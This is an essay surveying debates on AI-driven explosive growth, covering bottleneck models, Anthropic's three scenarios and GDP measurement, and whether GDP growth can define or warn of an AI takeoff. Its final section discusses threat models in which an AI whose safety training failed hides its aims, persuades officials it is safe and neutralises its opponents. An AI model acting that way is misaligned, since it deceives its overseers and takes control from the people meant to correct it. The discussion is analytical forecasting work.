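The condition about spending again reflects the Baumol effect. That condition fails if people shift their spending to services they want from another person, or if production still depends on scarce materials or on jobs too messy to automate fully. This is also one reason AI differs from a sudden influx of workers. A million AI systems on servers could not directly lay bricks, care for patients or spend wages in shops, as a million immigrants could.

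Some of the conditions are more convincing than others. Cyberattacks would have to wipe out almost 9% of output to turn a year of 15% growth into one of 5%, and cause further losses every year to keep growth that low. Explosive progress in technology isn't necessary, since Erdil and Besiroglu's model reaches 30% growth without any if AI workers are cheap enough. The argument depends mainly on the conditions about automation and spending, and both are claims about how long bottlenecks will last.

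Moll has also bet on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets the terms: he and Andrew Ho win if US real GDP per person does not rise by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At those odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if the chance of such a year is 20%. The bet therefore shows only that Moll and Ho think the chance is below 20% and the other side thinks it is higher. Even that is approximate, because the winnings might be worth less in an economy growing that fast.

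Hammond criticizes the growth models themselves. In the simplest ones, output rises in exact proportion to capital. If it rises even slightly less, growth eventually fades, and if it rises slightly more, growth accelerates without limit. Hammond considers such "knife-edge" models useful as thought experiments but unreliable as forecasts.

Erdil and Besiroglu's result doesn't require exactly constant returns to capital, because their model includes research, which makes up for some diminishing returns. Hammond replies that they estimated the returns to research from human researchers, and he expects those returns to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply. He cites evidence that American research productivity halves every 13 years. But at that rate, doubling research effort every 13 years, or raising it by 5.5% a year, is enough to keep growth steady. The number of AI researchers could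 grow much faster than that, at least for a while.

He also doubts that rapid growth in one industry spreads to the rest. A pizzeria that reinvests its profits can make pizza ever more cheaply, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza don't help much with those. This is a good argument against expecting AI that excels at a few things to make growth explode, but it is weaker if AI can learn the work of other industries too.

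Hammond nevertheless expects an "intelligence explosion" and faster scientific progress. He thinks productivity tends to rise by a fixed amount each year, rather than a fixed percentage, and that major technologies occasionally increase that amount. AI would then produce a period of faster growth, possibly a dramatic one, that fades as the economy approaches a new level. He finds it hard to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year.

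### Why bottlenecks might give way

A task that holds back a whole economy is very profitable to improve. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. As AI removed one bottleneck, investment would move on to the next. He suggests treating AI systems as a new kind of worker whose numbers can grow with investment, since the slow growth of human labour is the main limit on growth in the model. He also notes that the model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI improving itself.

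Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them. The prospect of profit also doesn't guarantee that a bottleneck will be removed. Health care and construction have offered large rewards for higher productivity for decades, yet both remain labour-intensive. His argument holds only if AI is better at removing these bottlenecks than earlier technologies were.

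Davidson and his co-authors have a model of linked research sectors that can produce explosive growth. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they acknowledge that the model's elasticity of 1 rules out human tasks holding everything back. With a lower elasticity, additional AI workers would add less and less to output and growth would trail off, but they show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this. This matches the earlier arithmetic, in which output grows by 23% a year if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 10% a year. They add that when the feedback is only just strong enough to cause an explosion, its effects may take many decades to arrive.

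An elasticity of 1 makes a great difference because partial automation can then be enough. Charles Jones published the exact condition, with a proof by ChatGPT, in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026). Let *a* be the automated share of production tasks and *b* the automated share of research tasks. Let *e* be the percentage by which output rises when the stock of ideas grows by 1%, and let *h* measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. Output becomes infinite in a finite time if

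*e* × *b* > *h* × (1 − *a*)

If *a*, *b* and *h* are all one half, *e* only has to exceed one half. Jones and Tonetti's model has a lower elasticity, so the explosion can't happen until the last weak links are gone.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports similarly fast growth from partial automation in the group's GATE model. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, but exceeding 30% requires automating around 50 to 70%. Again, the result depends on how easily tasks can replace one another, and also on how quickly automation happens. In the worked example, automating 30% of tasks doubled output over ten years. If the same change took four years, growth would average almost 20% a year over that period and then stop.

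Robots could remove the physical bottlenecks. Korinek and colleagues estimate that cognitive occupations employ 62% of American workers and that labour earns 60% of national income, so cognitive work is about 37% of all costs. If AI did all of it at no cost, output would rise, according to the simple formula, to between 1.6 and 2.6 times its present level, before counting any new capital. Growth of 15% a year would produce even the larger increase in less than seven years. A longer explosion would therefore need machines that do physical work as well, or so much new equipment that the remaining workers became far more productive.

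### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek, Charles Jones and their colleagues built the most detailed recent model that combines AI and bottlenecks, for Anthropic's research institute. It covers the United States up to 2030 and uses an elasticity of 0.5, which builds in weak links.

It divides work into tasks, weighted by pay, and starts with three quantities: the share of work AI can affect, the share of that work for which people actually use AI, and the productivity gain each time they do. Multiplying these together, and then by labour's share of income, gives the rise in TFP. In the middle scenario, with the productivity gain of 57% entered as its natural logarithm, 0.45, the calculation is

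0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%

This is close to Acemoglu's method. But automation also moves work from people to machines, so firms buy more equipment and computing power. By 2030 the capital stock is 14% larger than it would be without AI, and the displaced workers who find new jobs add to output elsewhere. GDP therefore rises by 8.3%, much more than total factor productivity does.

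| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
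| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, growth would be 2%, so AI adds less than half a point in the modest scenario. All three scenarios use the same elasticity, so the difference between 2.4% and 15.4% growth comes mostly from how much work AI does and how productive it is, although the scenarios also vary in how many new tasks appear for people and how easily displaced workers find jobs. Bottlenecks of this strength therefore don't rule out double-digit growth within a few years, but AI would have to spread extremely quickly to produce it. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people did about 1.4% of all work with AI in mid-2026. The extreme scenario requires that share to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years.

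The Baumol effect appears in the extreme scenario's wages. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34% higher, because manual and personal work has become the scarce part of production. Growth of 15% would also be hard to sustain, because the model leaves out advances in robotics, so AI can never take over more than the 62% of work that is cognitive.

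The model may also understate growth. Korinek and colleagues assume that research spending rises with GDP, so AI expands research only by making the economy larger. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is just 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. New ideas in the model don't lead to further automation, which rules out the feedback that produces growth explosions in other models. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says that more than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate AI's effect on technological progress, and that some thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment.

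Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are growing (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

They also asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. When they put the answers into the model, the median result was growth of 5.3% in the year to 2030. In Karger and colleagues' survey, members of the public forecast growth directly, and their median was 2.4% a year for the late 2020s. The surveys used different samples and slightly different periods, but the gap suggests that many people expect AI to do a great deal without expecting much growth to follow. They may be underestimating the growth their own beliefs imply, or expecting bottlenecks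 that the model leaves out.

### Regulation, energy and experiments

Regulation is one of the bottlenecks the model leaves out. If the law requires a licensed person to approve a prescription or a building plan, AI can't replace that person, however capable it becomes.

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine fits Yudkowsky's claim that most of the delay comes after the design. Moderna designed it in January 2020, within about two days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it eleven months later, after a trial with about 30,000 volunteers. But vaccines normally take years, so governments and companies had removed most of the usual delay once they had a strong enough reason, which shows that even strict regulation can loosen quickly in an emergency.

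Hammond doubts that institutions could cope with a general acceleration. China's growth of 10% a year started from a low base, whereas he compares explosive growth in a rich country to a car going from 60 to 600 miles an hour in four seconds. He argues that anyone who forecasts such growth is implicitly forecasting widespread violations of property rights and a change of political regime. That is a reason to expect strong resistance, but it doesn't show that the resistance would succeed everywhere.

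Energy is a different kind of limit because changing a rule doesn't produce more of it. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek separates inputs that people can reproduce, such as computers and robots, from land, raw materials and perhaps energy, which may become relatively more valuable. Suppose energy is 5% of costs, its supply is fixed and the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is 0.5. If all other inputs double, output rises to 1.9 times its original level. If they increase a hundredfold, output rises to only 17 times that level, and it can never exceed 20 times. A scarce input with a small share of costs therefore has little effect on the first few doublings of output but can prevent later ones.

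The speed of construction could matter sooner. Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital responds strongly to higher returns, partly because companies can build computing capacity in a year or two. With that assumption, GDP in their extreme scenario is 32% higher than without AI. The gain falls to 21% if the response is a third as strong, and rises to 43% if capital is available without limit at today's returns. If power stations and grid connections took longer to build than data centres, the gain would move towards 21%.

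Experiments limit research in much the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones argues that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. A drug company might get unlimited ideas for new molecules and still have to wait for the results of testing them in patients.

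AI research has a similar problem because experiments need computing power. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would go about five times faster with ten times the computing power. If that is right, research speed is roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power of 0.7. If research labour accounts for the remaining 0.3 and the stock of chips is fixed, better software would keep accelerating AI research only if the returns parameter *r* were above 3.3, far higher than any of the central estimates. A single offhand guess is weak evidence, and AI might learn to run much more efficient experiments. But if the guess is roughly right, a lasting acceleration in AI research would depend on building more chips and data centres.

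## What GDP counts and what it leaves out

Economic models of AI usually treat output as a single quantity. Real economies produce millions of things, and statisticians have to decide how much a doubling of one should count if the others stay the same. Their method works well while goods and prices change slowly. It gives stranger results when some things become thousands of times cheaper, when new things appear, or when nobody pays for what is produced, and advanced AI could cause all three at once.

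### How growth is built up

Statisticians weight the growth of each good by its share of spending, and then add up the results:

GDP growth = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

Suppose an online translation service accounts for 2% of spending. If people double their use of it and nothing else changes, it adds 2% × 100%, or about 2 percentage points, to GDP growth. Its price then falls by about 95%, which cuts its share of spending to 0.2%, even with the doubled use. The next doubling adds only 0.2 points, although it provides twice as many extra translations as the first.

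The justification for the smaller weight is that a price shows roughly what people will pay for one more unit, and at a very low price they use the service for things they hardly care about. But the price doesn't show how much they value the translations they already had.

The weights have to change as prices do. Until 1996, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, valued every year's output at the prices of one base year. Computer prices were falling so fast that its growth estimates depended heavily on which year it chose. It now uses chain-weighting, which compares each year's output with the previous year's, using prices from both years, and multiplies the yearly results together.

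*What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (Wentworth 2021) gives an example with two goods. People buy three units each of apples and brass, at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to $0.10, and people buy 15 units of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. At the old prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it rises by 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50. Chain-weighting takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which gives growth of 102%. The table extends the example by repeating the same improvement in brass every year.

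| Year | Growth at the previous year's prices | Growth at the current year's prices | Chain-weighted growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200% | 36% | 102% |
| 2 | 133% | 19% | 67% |
| 3 | 80% | 10% | 41% |
| 4 | 44% | 5% | 23% |

Brass production grows fivefold every year, but it adds less and less to total growth because spending on brass halves each year.

### Revolutions that make goods cheap

Wentworth thinks economic history looks much like this. US output has grown roughly sixfold since 1960, according to official figures. Yet he guesses that in 1960 a laptop, a smartphone or an internet connection would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's yearly income, if anyone could have made one. He concludes that GDP growth over long periods mostly measures the goods that technology has changed least, such as housing. If so, a smooth GDP curve is no evidence that technology advances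 smoothly. Even a huge jump in AI could leave the curve smooth, because the things AI didn't make cheaper would come to dominate spending.

Part of this argument depends on a method that the United States no longer uses. Wentworth's main calculation values past output at recent prices, so once a good becomes cheap, even its past growth counts for little. With chain-weighting, the table's first year still shows 102% growth however cheap brass becomes later. Wentworth mentions chain-weighting as an exception, but people replying to his essay point out that most rich countries use it. He is still right that repeated revolutions in one good have less and less effect on GDP growth. But if people were already spending a lot on that good, several years of high growth would come first.

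In other replies, commenters defend the small weights. Suppose everyone needs a medical device that costs $100 a year, and then a one-cent pill replaces it. The treatment is 10,000 times cheaper, but each person is only $99.99 a year better off. A rich American in 1960 might have paid the price of many houses for one smartphone, but the whole country could not have paid a hundred times its wealth for today's technology. Wentworth accepts that old prices are also a poor measure of value, though he still thinks they show how strange the present would look to someone from 1960.

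A more technical reply is that goods can keep their weight in GDP as they get cheaper. If the price of something falls by a factor of ten and people buy ten times as much of it, its share of spending stays the same, and GDP growth keeps reflecting the improvement. If they buy even more, its share rises. In response, Wentworth limits his claim to revolutions in which price falls by a larger factor than use rises.

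AI has not yet met that condition. Korinek and McKelvey estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) that US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, even though the price of a given level of AI performance fell by about 94% a year. AI's weight in the economy is therefore growing. Wentworth's argument may apply later, once people have as much AI as they want, but it doesn't explain why GDP growth has stayed ordinary so far.

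### New goods after full automation

Wentworth's argument, like the Baumol effect, depends on there being some goods that AI does not make cheaper. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that measured growth could stay modest even if machines made everything, because they would also make new kinds of goods.

In his simplest example, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1% a year. People get less and less out of extra food, so they move their spending to music, and GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. Everyone has as much food as they would have had anyway, and music as well, yet growth is lower.

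If the quartets later disappear, GDP falls further. The economy then produces the same food as it would have if nobody had invented quartets, but its recorded GDP is lower. Real GDP therefore depends on the route an economy takes as well as on what it ends up producing. This problem is avoided only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions at every level of income, and real people don't behave this way.

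Trammell's more extreme model resembles the market for books. Anyone can now get unlimited free copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, so production of that book has in a sense already exploded, but readers spend their money on new books instead. In the model, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but by then people have moved their spending to goods still scarce. The goods closest to becoming free grow explosively, but they make up almost none of total spending, so total growth stays constant.

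The same could happen after full automation. Suppose robots double the output of every old good each year, but people spend 98.5% of their money on new goods whose quantity is not growing. Measured GDP growth would then be 1.5% a year.

Critics reply that Trammell's mechanism is the Baumol effect under another name. They also argue that automation mostly makes existing goods cheaper instead of creating goods that would otherwise never have existed, so people's past spending is a reasonable guide to how they will spend when they are richer. The mechanism is similar to Baumol's, but it doesn't need a job that only humans can do, so showing that machines can do every job would not refute it. The critics' stronger point is that the mechanism requires the new goods to improve slowly. It isn't obvious why they would improve slowly if robots make them too, and if they improve faster than the old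 goods, growth would be higher.

Trammell's estimates leave the effect of full automation on measured growth very uncertain. Robots that can build more robots could multiply very quickly. Some octopuses can reproduce 250,000-fold in a year, which he takes as a minimum for what is physically possible. If machines do everything, his middle 50% range for the peak growth rate runs from ten to a trillion times today's rate. But he also gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as land or human contact, permanently limits growth before it has risen tenfold. His overall median is a peak of about ten times today's rate, roughly where explosive growth begins.

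### Services that nobody pays for

A free service adds nothing directly to consumer spending, and it can lower GDP by replacing something people used to buy. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, 2025) gives photography as an example. People took 80 billion photos in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2021, while the cost of each fell from about 50 cents to nothing. Spending on film and developing almost disappeared, and phones then replaced most cameras.

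AI could provide large benefits that add little to GDP. One reply to Wentworth imagines a pill that gives everyone 30 more years of healthy life. If the pill starts out expensive and slowly gets cheaper, it adds a lot to GDP. If it is almost free from the start, it adds very little, and GDP might even fall as people stop buying other health care.

GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) is an attempt to measure such gains. Researchers offer people money to give up a service for a month and make some of them follow through on their choice, which gives people a reason to answer truthfully. For example, a person who would accept $40 to leave Facebook for a month, but not $35, values it at between $35 and $40. The researchers add these values to ordinary income and calculate how fast the total grows.

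In experiments in 2016 and 2017, the median American Facebook user wanted about $38 a month to give it up. A later study of about 40,000 people in 13 countries found a median of $31, though 19% would leave for less than $5 and 27% wanted more than $100. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues calculate in *GDP-B* (2019) that counting Facebook would have raised US growth by 0.05 to 0.11 points a year. Counting improvements in smartphones would have added more, about 0.63 points a year, according to the final paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new measurement for the value of free goods* (2025).

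Brynjolfsson's more recent surveys cover 24 categories of digital services, which together give the average American benefits worth about $900 a month, or 18% of income, beyond what people pay for them. Leaving out these benefits has a large effect on the level of GDP but a smaller one on its growth. If all of that value had appeared over 20 years, it would have added about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth.

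In these surveys, which ran in December 2024 and March 2025, the median value people placed on ChatGPT was $25 a month. If all of America's roughly 270 million adults valued it that much, the total would be about $80 billion a year, or around a quarter of a percent of GDP. The average could be well above the median if some people depend on it heavily. AI has also improved greatly since the surveys. Brynjolfsson calls the results very preliminary.

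Adding up the categories may count some benefits twice, because the method allows for people switching between two map services but not between social media and news. People may also want a lot of money to give up something they wish they used less. Brynjolfsson cites research attributing 31% of social media use to a lack of self-control. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises the related concern that a product can manipulate the preferences these surveys measure.

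### When the same money buys something better

Quality is harder to measure than quantity. In the 1990s, the economist William Nordhaus studied the price of light rather than the price of the candles, oil, bulbs and electricity people used to make it. He found that conventional price indices had overstated the rise in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of roughly a thousand, or about 3.5 percentage points a year. The indices tracked the cost of lamps and fuel but missed most of the improvement in how much light they gave.

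AI presents the same difficulty at a much faster pace. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares two ways of tracking the prices companies charged for their AI models between January 2025 and July 2026. Prices fell by about 7% a year if you follow each model over time, but by about 40% a year, with a plausible range of 10 to 59%, if you adjust for the ability of the models on sale. The first method misses most of the fall because companies tend to release a better model at a similar price instead of cutting the price of an old one. US statisticians use the first method for software in the consumer price index.

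Korinek and McKelvey's 94% fall in price is much larger than Zhu's, partly because they track the cheapest model at each level of performance, while Zhu's index covers all models on sale. If spending rises by 142% in a year, as Korinek and McKelvey estimate it did in 2025, a 40% fall in price implies four times as much AI output as the year before, while a 94% fall implies forty times as much.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that total AI output, including the training of new models, grew by over 2,000% in 2025 after adjusting for quality. They calculate that if all of this improvement passed into final goods and services, it would have added at most 2 points to US growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. Chain-weighting limits the 2025 figure by averaging growth measured at 2024 and 2025 prices. AI computing was about 0.3% of GDP in 2024, so its growth would add about 7 points at 2024 prices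 but only 0.7 points at the much lower prices of 2025, which averages to roughly 4 points.

Even 4 points is probably much too high. Most AI is an ingredient in other products, like the flour in bread, and counts towards GDP only through what those products are worth. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) objects that a 2,000% rise in quality-adjusted output doesn't mean users get 2,000% more value, since they may gain little from extra speed or ability beyond a certain point. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, though the data were thin. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain, and they don't claim that the official growth figures are far wrong today. They worry more about AI replacing workers in the future instead of helping them, because the gains would no longer be limited by how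 much people can do.

### AI that stays inside the company

The sudden-explosion view depends on AI systems improving AI inside the company that built them, where no sale takes place. National accounts still count some of this, because they treat software that a firm makes for its own use as investment, and the latest international standard adds AI as a subcategory of software. But according to the IMF's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, statisticians value such assets by what they cost to make.

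This can make rapid progress look small. Suppose engineers would have charged $100 million to write a program, and the company's AI writes the same program with $1 million of computing. The accounts record $1 million of investment unless statisticians lower their estimate of the price of software. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) finds that no official price index captures the fall in the price of AI. An AI company could therefore greatly speed up its own research while the accounts recorded little more than its spending on chips, electricity and staff.

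Firms also spend money on preparing data, testing models and reorganising work around AI. Brookings' *Counting AI* argues that much of this spending is investment, although the accounts treat it as an everyday cost. Corrections of this kind have been small so far. Experimental estimates in BEA's *Toward Economics Statistics On* suggest that counting the data firms produce for themselves as investment would have raised average annual US growth between 2002 and 2024 by 0.07 percentage points.

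### Harms and risks

GDP adds up production without subtracting most of the damage that comes with it. Brookings lists several harms from AI that GDP leaves out, including privacy loss, greater exposure to cyberattacks and the lost value of creative work that companies use to train models. Some harms raise GDP. If AI makes fraud more common and families pay for protection against it, their spending counts as consumption, although they are only trying to regain the safety they had before.

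Risk is a larger omission. Suppose a new AI system raises output by 1% and creates a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. GDP would include the extra output immediately but wouldn't reflect the danger unless the catastrophe happened. GDP could therefore rise while the risk that most concerns some people, losing control of AI, was also rising.

### Growth that changes little

GDP can also grow fast without improving people's lives or transforming the world. If a country's population doubles and everyone lives as before, GDP doubles but nobody is richer. It also rises when people work longer hours, or when a family that used to cook at home starts eating in restaurants. GDP includes investment too, so robots that mainly built more robots could make it grow by 30% a year while ordinary people consumed no more than before.

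GDP growth can even rise because people lose something they value. Trammell points out that if the last bottleneck to growth were something like live performances by humans, banning them would make GDP growth explode but leave people worse off.

Going back to fixed prices would not help. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output at last year's prices would rise enormously, but in Trammell's view the economy would not have exploded in any meaningful way. An economy can also grow quickly without looking strange, by building more of the same houses, cars and factories, as countries do when they catch up with richer ones.

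### What growth of 3% could rule out

GDP growth is a weighted average across the economy, so an ordinary figure could hide rapid growth in one part of it. For example, GDP could grow by 3% while everything outside that part grows by 2%.

| Fast part's share of spending | Its growth in a year |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 1% | 102% |
| 0.1% | 1,002% |

If GDP is growing at 3%, there therefore can't be a boom across half of what people currently buy, unless the other half is shrinking or the price figures are badly wrong. Errors in measuring quality are unlikely to change that conclusion at AI's present size. Even adding all of Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound for 2025 would raise growth only from 3% to 7%, which is fast but far from explosive.

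GDP could grow at the same 3% while an AI industry doubled every year from a small base, or while an AI system inside a laboratory already did most of the research on its successor. People could also be getting large benefits from free services and facing a growing risk of catastrophe. In principle, 3% growth could even follow full automation, if people had moved nearly all their spending to new goods that improve slowly. The number of robots and their energy use might then be growing explosively even though GDP was not.

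## Whether GDP growth can define a takeoff or warn of one

People in the takeoff debate rely on GDP despite these gaps. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Others treat GDP growth as a warning sign, arguing that transformative AI must be at least five years away because otherwise AI would already be adding noticeably to growth.

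In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argues against using GDP growth to define a takeoff or to warn of one. He thinks people should care most about the point of no return, his term for when they lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk. That could be the day a dangerous system finishes training, or it could come years earlier. He thinks people are more likely to lose influence gradually than in a single day.

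### Two effects with different delays

Kokotajlo argues that AI's capabilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return. Each requires certain abilities and follows them after some delay. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays are similar.

Suppose AI that could transform the economy exists in 2030, but firms need six years to build the robots and factories and reorganise their work, so growth rises in 2036. Suppose also that AI that could bring about the point of no return arrives later, in 2033, but needs only a year to do so. People then lose control in 2034, two years before growth rises. If firms needed only three years, growth would rise in 2033 and give a year's warning.

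Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the delay before the point of no return could be shorter than the delay before economic growth accelerates. To speed up the whole economy, AI probably has to be cheaper than the many workers it replaces, but a single system that secretly guided a political faction could be worth running at a million dollars a day. New products spread slowly because they need testing and factories and because established firms resist competitors, whereas power can change hands quickly, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI whose safety training had failed might only need to persuade powerful people that the training had worked, which many of them would want to believe, and might not have to conquer anything.

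The point of no return could also come without an AI that seeks power. In a cold war, governments might keep their best systems off the market, so these would add little to growth. AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on safety measures. Kokotajlo notes that dozens of groups could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could greatly speed up world growth.

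These examples show that the point of no return could come before growth rises, but they don't show that this is likely. Kokotajlo said in the essay that his arguments were inconclusive. In a later review of it, he wrote that the point of no return will probably come first and that most of the risk from AI lies in cases where it does. He also reported that Christiano was still unconvinced. Christiano expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one is available.

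Christiano's reply is strongest for software, which companies can sell to millions of people within weeks. It is weaker for robots and factories, and weaker still if the decisive system never goes on sale. The point of no return is also much harder to observe than GDP, which statisticians publish every quarter. People might argue for years about whether they had already lost control.

### When the growth test gives the wrong answer

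Kokotajlo calls a takeoff slow to the extent that people get a chance to prepare before the point of no return. In a slow takeoff, people learn from smaller failures what can go wrong, many worry about AI, several projects with different kinds of system are near the lead, and the world is already changing in strange ways. He describes two scenarios in which Christiano's test would classify the takeoff differently.

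In one scenario, companies invent useful robots and self-driving cars several years before anyone builds AI capable of taking control, but deploying the robots and cars takes all of those years. Meanwhile, weaker AI earns large profits, some systems fail alarmingly and the public becomes worried. Then a company builds a much more powerful AI that hides its aims and quickly neutralises its opponents. AI research speeds up, and by the time the robots are at work everywhere, far more advanced machines have arrived too. Annual world GDP growth jumps from 3% to 300%, with no period of 30% growth in between. Under Christiano's definition, this is a fast takeoff, even though people had years of warning.

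In the other, a government joins a leading AI company and takes over the major computing centres. Together they build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 an hour to run, or $20 million for a 2,000-hour year, which is far too much for ordinary office work. But the AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, so the point of no return comes soon. High costs, scarce computing power and the remaining restrictions on the AI then slow economic growth, and world output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year. This counts as a slow takeoff, although people lost control near the beginning.

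Both scenarios depend on an AI that can outmanoeuvre governments while adding little to the economy, which is more plausible for a new system than for one that has been on sale for several years. Even at $20 million a year, an AI that good at science might pay for itself in chip design or drug research. But the scenarios can count against the test as a definition even if they are unlikely, because a definition should classify unlikely cases correctly too.

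Less dramatically, regulation could keep GDP growth low even as AI becomes very capable, as Yudkowsky expects. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short forum post, argues that people need a term for a world where very strong AI tools don't make everybody rich because governments keep them out of housing and medicine. Such tools could still matter a great deal, because the rules that stop AI from changing how firms build houses would probably not stop researchers from using it to make AI safer.

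### European conquest before 1700

Kokotajlo's example is the expansion of Europe. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the world's oceans. Kokotajlo thinks it was already very hard by then for anyone else to prevent European dominance. Yet world output in 1700 still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and growth in world output became clearly noticeable only around 1850. Christiano described a slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo replies that, if so, the equivalent of the European conquests should come before the growth.

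A reader replied in the comments that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by 1700. The reader used population figures, which are a rough guide to output when income per person changed slowly.

| Period | UK population growth per year | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

These rates look tiny today, but the reader pointed out that 0.14% a year was very fast for its time. If the world's population had grown that quickly from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied by about 4,000, whereas the usual estimates imply that it multiplied by roughly 50.

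Kokotajlo replied with estimates that world output grew 0.27% a year in the 16th century, 0.12% in the first half of the 17th and 0.40% in the second half. Growth had reached 0.47% in the first half of the 14th century, so an observer could have dismissed the faster growth as noise or recovery until about 1700, when the conquests were well under way.

The two ended up with fairly similar views. In the reader's modern version of the history, American output doubles in 15 years (about 5% growth a year), then again in seven (about 10%), and the change becomes obvious only during the second doubling. Kokotajlo found this plausible, though he also took faster scenarios seriously. He accepted that growth in the most advanced countries is a better guide than world growth, and he gave the historical example less weight than before.

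The table is weaker evidence than this suggests that a change in growth would have given warning. Growth in the UK accelerated before 1700, but Spain conquered much more of the Americas in that period, and Spain's population growth barely accelerated. Someone looking for that warning would have had to watch the right country. The estimates are also uncertain, and one case can't show how often conquest comes before growth.

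### How AI and people combine

Another objection to the four-year test is that AI can improve smoothly and still fail it. By the time AI noticeably affects total output, that output may be about to double in a single year.

Christiano replied with his simple model, which adds AI output to human output. If AI output triples every year, total output roughly doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is slow.

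This depends on AI output growing no faster than about threefold a year. Let AI output be *x* times human output, and let it grow by a factor of *g* a year while human output stays the same. Total output doubles within a year once 1 + *gx* = 2(1 + *x*), which gives

*x* = 1 / (*g* − 2)

If *g* is 10, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people. Total output has then grown by 12% over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. This would be true even if AI output grew smoothly and predictably, by exactly tenfold every year for a decade.

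Simple addition also assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for people. If the two do better together than separately, AI raises output earlier. Economists can represent this with the elasticity of substitution:

total output = (human output^*p* + AI output^*p*)^(1/*p*), where *p* = 1 − 1/elasticity

Suppose people and AI could each produce 100 units of output alone. Together they produce 200 if they are perfect substitutes, 238 if the elasticity of substitution between them is 5, and 400 if it is 2. The table shows how much total output grows over the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. The takeoff is slow if that growth is at least 100%.

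| Yearly growth in AI output | Perfect substitutes | Elasticity 5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 98% | 144% | 305% |
| Fivefold | 33% | 51% | 117% |
| Tenfold | 12% | 21% | 52% |

A little ordinary growth in human output would bring the 98% up to 100%. The same fivefold annual growth in AI output produces a fast takeoff with perfect substitutes and a slow one with an elasticity of substitution of 2. If AI takes over only 30% of tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, total output never exceeds 1.43 times its old level, so neither doubling happens and the test can't classify the takeoff as fast or slow.

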